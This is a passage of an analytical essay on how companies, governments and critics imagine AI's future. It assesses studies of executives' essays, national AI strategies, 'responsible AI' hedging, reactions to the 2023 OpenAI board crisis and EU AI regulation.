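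The word "increasingly" is the weak point in the first part of this argument, because it needs a comparison with the past. Companies were already promoting their own visions of the future in 1939, when General Motors let visitors to the New York World's Fair ride above a model of America in 1960, full of motorways. *The Compulsory Imaginary*, the 2026 analysis of essays by two AI executives, accepts that industry leaders have long spoken on behalf of civilisation. It argues that technical knowledge is now concentrated in a few AI firms, which leaves journalists, critics and regulators less able to check what executives promise. This is a sensible suggestion, but it would need evidence from beyond the two essays.

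Companies can also fail to bring about the futures they imagine. At the 2018 workshop, Schäfer recalled three cities that technology companies were to deliver ready to use and that enthusiasts had hailed as the future of urban planning. Masdar City was behind schedule, Songdo had turned out less attractive than promised, and nobody had built PlanIt Valley. Schäfer added that the general idea of running cities with data was nevertheless still very much alive.

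The point about governing through making is much stronger, and ten Oever's firewalls illustrate it well. But it depends less on imaginaries than Mager and Katzenbach suggest, because people can govern by making things without anyone having imagined the result. Stahl, Fothergill, Ulnicane and Knight, who worked on ethics inside the Human Brain Project, told the same workshop that the project's grand vision had little influence on its daily work. They spent their time deciding how researchers could share data across countries, a matter that did not appear in any of the project's visions.

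A vision does not have democratic legitimacy just because a state holds it. South Korea's "atoms for development" took shape under a president who had rewritten the constitution to stay in power. *The Compulsory Imaginary* replies, in effect, that a state has to claim public authority openly, which gives opponents something to attack, while a company can describe a future that nobody could reach without that company. This is true of democracies, and it suggests asking whether the people affected can challenge a vision and change the outcome, whoever wrote it.

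### AI as seen in March 2020

Mager and Katzenbach apply this argument to AI in a short passage from March 2020, more than two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. They describe a hype around AI led by the "big five" technology companies, usually listed as Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Microsoft. Its central terms are vague, especially "artificial intelligence", and the companies give them meanings that suit their business. Governments then repeat the story. National AI strategies, which Katzenbach studied with Jascha Bareis, present the technology's arrival as inevitable, leaving countries to choose only whether to keep up. Markham's participants encountered the same sense of inevitability in everyday life.

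The list of companies is out of date. Two of the most widely read visions of AI's future came in 2024 from Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, neither of which is among the five. The larger point still holds, because both companies are private firms and Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet have invested billions of dollars in them.

The remark about vague terms also still applies. Altman wrote of an "Intelligence Age" that follows the Stone, Agricultural and Industrial Ages, much as Zuckerberg had placed a global community after tribes, cities and nations. Hardly anyone could say what evidence would show that such an age had not arrived.

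### Whether a chief executive's vision is collectively held

A vision set out in an essay by one executive can still be collectively held, provided other people have taken it up as their own.

Lucia, Vetter and Adubofour (2025), in *Behold the metaverse*, examined 428 media items that responded to Zuckerberg's 2021 announcement of the metaverse, a shared virtual world that was to succeed social networks. Most of the items amplified Meta's own message, despite objections from regulators and campaign groups. Yet few people moved their social lives into the metaverse. Even with Meta's name, budget and staff behind it and a helpful press, the vision did not become a future that society at large held in common. The spread of a vision through the media is rather poor evidence that people share it.

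In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Emilio Barkett treats the essays by Altman and Amodei as attempts to establish an imaginary that is still forming. He says that showing more would take evidence about their audiences. He finds the same rhetorical pattern in both essays. Each writer makes AI's arrival part of a longer story of human progress, and each admits to risks without letting them alter the conclusion. Since competitors have reason to sound different, Barkett attributes the likeness at least partly to the position the two firms share. But Amodei worked at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic, which could be a simpler explanation and should be ruled out first.

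The AI companies' visions meet some of Mager and Katzenbach's conditions for an imaginary more clearly than others. The visions have attracted enormous resources, and AI has entered everyday practice. Their resonance is less certain, because people can use a chatbot to write a letter without sharing Amodei's hope of a doubled human lifespan. We can fairly speak of an imaginary among AI developers, their investors and some governments, but calling it society's imaginary would require evidence about what everyone else wants.

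### A correct forecast and a doubtful inevitability

The people who forecast in 2020 that AI would matter greatly were right. By late 2026 AI systems carry out long programming tasks and prove new mathematical theorems, and a large part of the public uses them. "Hype" was the wrong word if it meant the promises were empty, and a critic who still treats the forecast as sales talk has missed what happened.

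The claim of inevitability is that AI had to arrive in its present form. That form includes who owns the systems, who may inspect them, what data they are trained on, how fast companies release them and which jobs they are used for first. Companies already differ on some of this. Some publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained system, so that anyone with the hardware can run it, while others only sell access. Since both arrangements exist, neither was the only one possible.

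Altman summed up the technical history as "deep learning worked". Barkett objects that this leaves out the specific firms, investors and research bets behind the result. The objection is fair, but Altman's statement is also true, and Barkett deliberately sets aside whether the executives' projections are accurate. This is a real weakness, because a government has to prepare for a correct forecast even if the forecaster profits from it, and would prepare differently for an unfounded one.

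Even where the forecasts came true, the outcome was not necessarily inevitable. The forecasts helped attract the money that paid for the chips and the researchers, so they may have helped bring that outcome about.

The best counterargument is that training the most capable models costs so much that a few very large organisations would probably have led the field under any vision of the future. But cost does not determine whether those organisations are companies or public bodies, or what rules they work under. Nuclear reactors were also expensive, yet the United States and South Korea built different institutions around them.

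## How later research has applied the framework to AI

Jasanoff and Kim compared two nuclear programmes and found two different national visions. Bareis and Katzenbach found much less variety when they compared AI policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany. All four governments presented AI as inevitable and massively disruptive. Bareis and Katzenbach call a national AI strategy a hybrid of policy and discourse, because it offers a vision of the future but also allocates money and sets rules. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, highlight the "lock-in" that Bareis and Katzenbach describe. Once governments have invested in AI and made promises about it, they are under pressure to produce returns and keep those promises, which gives them a reason to go on believing in the future they paid for.

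That study dealt only with governments and predates ChatGPT. Katzenbach and his collaborators have since extended the approach to companies, universities and campaigners, making the most direct use of the three claims in AI research. Richter, Katzenbach and Schäfer recommended the concept for studying AI in *Imaginaries of Artificial Intelligence*. At a 2024 conference panel, Katzenbach and Vanessa Richter asked how different groups negotiate imaginaries, "given their multiple, contested, and often strongly commodified character" (Stanusch, Rogers and colleagues, 2024, *AI Industry Expectations and Underperforming Imaginaries*). By then the three claims had become a premise of their research, although some of their own evidence casts doubt on it.

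### Forty interviews in three countries

Richter led a study with Katzenbach and Jing Zeng, for which they conducted 40 interviews with people from industry, government, universities, media and civil society in the United States, China and Germany. ZeMKI, their research centre at the University of Bremen, announced the study in *New Publication Explores Global AI Imaginaries* (2025). Richter draws the wider conclusions in a doctoral thesis, *Negotiating the future of AI* (2026).

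The vision of a global AI race appeared in all three countries, but ZeMKI stresses that it took different forms. Americans spoke of staying ahead through innovation, and Germans of keeping Europe sovereign through good regulation. In China the state set the direction, but interviewees doubted that the country could keep up. A second vision, of AI as a tool under human control, was common in Germany and the United States. Academics, campaigners and some researchers inside technology companies promoted it to counter the hype.

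The interviews are fairly good evidence that imagined digital futures are multiple. They also show that visions cross borders, which would have been hard to detect in the 2009 comparison of nations. The evidence that these futures are contested is weaker than it looks, because someone can believe both that AI is a tool and that their country must win the race to build it.

The evidence that imagined futures are commodified is mixed. The interviews confirmed that companies are very powerful in AI debates, but companies in Germany and China had also taken up visions that began with their governments. Mager and Katzenbach would lead us to expect the reverse. Richter concludes that "no individual stakeholder group entirely dominates the debate", though she adds that the largest technology firms try to be active in every part of it. A company such as Meta develops AI, lobbies on its regulation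 and runs the platforms where people argue about it. In the United States, companies also fund many of the university centres and advocacy groups that criticise them, so counting the participants in the debate would overstate how many are independent.

The Chinese part of the study is the weakest. The researchers interviewed no journalists or campaigners there, so the finding that the state drives Chinese visions rests on interviews with people in business and universities. This part is also dated. Richter notes that the arrival of ChatGPT in late 2022 influenced how interviewees saw AI's future, and those in China often regretted that their country had nothing like it. Her thesis's conclusion already mentions breakthroughs by the Chinese firm DeepSeek.

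The definition of imaginaries is also a problem. One of the three "imaginaries" from China, a technology culture focused on quick money that does lasting harm, is a complaint about the present. Richter's definition of AI imaginaries covers "(un)desirable futures", which allows for fears. But it also requires a vision to be dominant, which is odd in a study that reports counter-imaginaries.

Another contribution to the 2024 panel compared how leading newspapers in the same three countries imagine AI in healthcare. It found only slight differences, which it linked to American commercialism, Chinese national development and German hesitancy. National character therefore still helps explain how AI is imagined, though less than it did for nuclear power.

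### "Responsible AI" as a hedge

Companies' own documents provide the most direct evidence that they write visions to suit their interests. In *Strategising imaginaries*, Mao, Richter and Katzenbach (2025) analysed material that firms based in China, Germany and the United States produced between 2017 and 2023. They identified a group of "hedging" imaginaries, including "Responsible AI", "Trustworthy AI" and "AI for Good", which the firms promoted in their publications and through their networks.

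A company that does not know whether strict rules are coming can hedge, or limit its losses either way, by promising responsible AI. If the rules arrive, it can point to the promise to show that it was ready, and until then it can use the promise to argue that nobody needs them. The phrase also works in Beijing, Berlin and Washington because it does not specify to whom the company is responsible. Some interviewees in the United States told Richter and her colleagues that the ethics departments of large technology companies have limited power, so the promise may bind a company very little.

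Mao and her co-authors presented an earlier version in Berlin in November 2024. According to the announcement, the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science's *Strategising Imaginaries of AI Governance* (2024), they argued that these imaginaries also shape public policies that ultimately serve corporate interests. This is plausible, but company documents show only what firms said and recommended. To show that a recommendation changed a law, a researcher would need successive drafts of the law, records of meetings or the officials' own accounts. Documents are also poor evidence of motive, and some of the people who wrote about responsible AI were presumably sincere.

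### Five days at OpenAI

In November 2023 the board of OpenAI dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him within five days. Stanusch and Rogers (2026), in *How AI is imagined by industry during the Sam Altman controversy*, used the uproar to study how people in and around the industry imagined AI. They cite Mager and Katzenbach only in passing, for the point that imaginaries reflect what their creators want, but their results are relevant to all three claims.

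They collected about 1,900 LinkedIn posts by searching for Altman's name. For X, they used Google searches on AI research, justice, safety, ethics, risk and harms to list 101 websites of AI-related organisations, then looked for three staff accounts from each. This produced about 1,700 posts, of which roughly 280 mentioned Altman or OpenAI. They then mapped which hashtags appeared together and who reposted whom, and read a small sample closely.

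They found three emerging imaginaries on LinkedIn. In "Techno-Hagiography", users cast Altman as the hero of his return, in one case as a "Tech Hercules". They used "Longtermism" for talk of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses people across most intellectual work, and of the human extinction it might cause. In "Regulatory Ambivalence", users said that AI needed governing but that governments were not competent to do it.

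Stanusch and Rogers argue that the industry uses such visions to handle criticism in two ways. *Premediation* turns attention to a future that seems already to have arrived, so that present complaints look small. *Preclusion* accepts that a problem exists but presents the industry as best placed to solve it. Preclusion resembles the "hedging" that Mao and colleagues describe, and its appearance in both company documents and social media posts makes the pattern more credible.

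Posts on X were less favourable to the industry. Some users demanded immediate government regulation, and others attacked the dominance of white men in technology companies. Stanusch and Rogers conclude that the AI industry's monopolisation of the future "is not (yet) complete".

The conclusion is probably right, but the contrast between the platforms is less certain. Searching for Altman's name on a professional networking site will find his admirers, while building a list of organisations from searches for "AI justice" and "AI harms" will find critics, so some of the difference between LinkedIn and X may come from how the researchers chose their posts. A few weeks of posts also cannot show that any of these visions has lasting institutional support, and Stanusch and Rogers sensibly call them "emerging". They found no concern about AI's effects on the climate or on workers, but this may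 reflect that particular week more than the wider debate.

Even within one company, people imagine AI differently. In another study on the 2024 panel, Microsoft researchers interviewed colleagues who had used the company's assistant Copilot and found contrasting visions among them. The term "the industry" likewise covers both the board members who dismissed Altman and the people who celebrated his return.

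### Warnings and criticism as imaginaries

Stanusch and Rogers treat warnings about superhuman AI as benefiting the industry because they distract from present harms. This is hard to reconcile with what some of those giving the warnings want. Oldenburg and Papyshev analysed a text by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues that misaligned superhuman AI would wipe out humanity. MIRI calls for an international effort to halt or severely restrict AI development, and complains that the laboratories are not taking the problem seriously. A company would struggle to sell its products with that message. The LinkedIn posts also don't show that people who fear extinction care less about racial bias.

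Oldenburg and Papyshev compare MIRI's text with two others. The investor Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* represents accelerationism, the view that society should develop technology as fast as possible. The research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) represents critical AI scholarship, which concentrates on harms such as surveillance and exploited labour. Scholars who study imaginaries tend to identify them in other people's thinking, so it is useful that this comparison applies the concept to companies' critics as well as to their supporters.

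Oldenburg and Papyshev's main conclusion is less convincing. They argue that all three groups treat AI's path as already determined, which narrows the choices open to governments. Yet by their own account, DAIR believes that people can reshape or refuse AI, and MIRI wants an "off switch". Both positions assume that people can still change course. One text per group is also weak evidence for what they call three dominant narratives.

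Nobody desires extinction, so MIRI's warning counts as an imaginary only under the looser definitions, which don't require the imagined future to be desirable. Oldenburg and Papyshev can show what MIRI assumes about society and who it thinks should act, but their analysis leaves open the most important question, whether a powerful AI system would turn against people, because that depends on how such systems behave. Readers may also wrongly take the term "imaginary" to mean that the warning is false.

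### The European Union's rules

In *How Brussels reproduces Silicon Valley technosolutionism*, Oleart and Flores Moleón (2026) argue that European regulation does not offer a public alternative to corporate visions of AI. Technosolutionism means treating social problems as technical ones that technology can fix. They do not cite Mager and Katzenbach's introduction, but they borrow the concept of discursive closure from Markham's contribution to the same issue and reach much the same concern about companies.

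They compared the ethics guidelines that an expert group wrote for the European Commission in 2019, the 2024 AI Act, and the 2025 voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models. For each document they asked, among other things, what future it promised, what it treated as a risk and whom it made responsible.

The expert group had warned that no code could replace ethical reasoning, and wanted AI developers to consider the environment and consult the people affected. The AI Act sorts AI systems by risk and bans a few uses outright, but otherwise presents AI as something that will benefit almost every area of life. Companies that sign the code of practice write their own safety frameworks, define what level of systemic risk is acceptable, and report to the Commission's AI Office. Oleart and Flores Moleón read this as a gradual shift towards trust based on documentation instead of public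 debate. They also criticise the code for neglecting AI's environmental impact and the human labour behind the models, although under its transparency chapter providers are expected to record energy consumption.

Their best evidence is the code, which gives companies a formal role in deciding how much risk the public should bear. This is a concrete case of firms taking over some of the work of governing.

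Other parts of the argument are weaker. They make much of the fact that the AI Act refers to "providers" and never names the big technology companies, but laws normally assign duties by role. They say in their title that Brussels *reproduces* Silicon Valley's thinking, yet all three documents come from the European side. They cite evidence that no industry spends more on lobbying in Brussels than technology, which makes the influence likely but does not show which ideas came from the lobbyists. European officials had their own reasons to hope for growth from technology long before OpenAI existed.

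In November 2025 the Commission proposed loosening some of its digital laws, including parts of the AI Act. Many campaigners saw this as a betrayal, while Oleart and Flores Moleón see it as an acceleration of the technosolutionism already expressed in the Act. They may be right, but if passing the law and weakening it both express the same imaginary, it is hard to say what the Commission could do that would count against their reading.

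They also dismiss AGI as a "longstanding myth" of Silicon Valley leaders. That was already a poor description of the technology when the article appeared in August 2026, and their argument does not depend on it, because a government can take very capable AI seriously and still object to letting its makers set the rules.

### Visions or market signals

An economist might find most of this analysis unnecessary. Companies that need vast amounts of capital and fear regulation have obvious reasons to describe a wonderful future. Calling AI inevitable supports their valuations, and saying it will cure disease makes them harder to regulate. On this reading, the essays by Altman and Amodei are ordinary market signals, and the concept of an imaginary adds nothing to the explanation.

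Barkett raises this objection in *The Compulsory Imaginary* and says that it "is not wrong" but incomplete. The signalling account assumes that we already know who the executive is and what he wants. Barkett replies that a chief executive who writes about the fate of civilisation is also creating a role for himself, as an authorised steward of humanity's future, and that this role brings new interests. Disclosure rules might be enough if the essays were only public relations, but if they help to create the companies' authority, regulators have a harder problem, because people may already defer to a company by the time it discloses its interests.

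Barkett justifies applying the concept to companies by arguing that a company's vision, like a state's, makes one distribution of authority look natural. He presents the extension from nations to firms as his own contribution and does not cite Mager and Katzenbach, who had made companies central five years earlier. Two lines of research thus reached the same conclusion separately, which mildly supports the idea.

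Barkett's evidence fits the reply less well than he suggests. Amodei opens by objecting to AI leaders who talk like "a prophet leading their people to salvation", and then predicts the defeat of most diseases. Barkett calls this *self-exemption*, meaning that the writer disowns a prophet's authority and then uses it. He says ordinary caution would have narrowed the claims that follow, but Amodei does narrow them. Amodei lists five things that slow progress however intelligent the AI is, such as the speed of physical experiments. He predicts 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years, although he is open to the idea of a thousand years of progress in that time.

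Barkett concedes that he has not shown stabilisation. That concession also weakens his answer to the economist, because an executive becomes a steward of humanity only if other people treat him as one.

Katzenbach's later work gives the economist some support, since "hedging" is a strategy, and companies that adapt their visions to regulatory pressure behave much as a signalling account predicts. Americans in the interview study similarly said that companies talk about "AI" in public because it sells, but about particular kinds of model in the office. If strategic motives fully explain these visions, "commodified" describes them very well but "imaginary" does so poorly, because the people who produce them do not quite share them.

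The two accounts predict different behaviour from people with nothing to invest. A signal aimed at investors need not persuade officials, whereas Barkett's account requires officials to come to see the future as the executives do. In its 2025 plan for AI, quoted by Oleart and Flores Moleón, the European Commission expects the next generation of models to bring a leap towards AGI. The officials may have adopted this expectation from the executives, as Barkett's account requires, or they may have watched the models improve and drawn their own conclusion.
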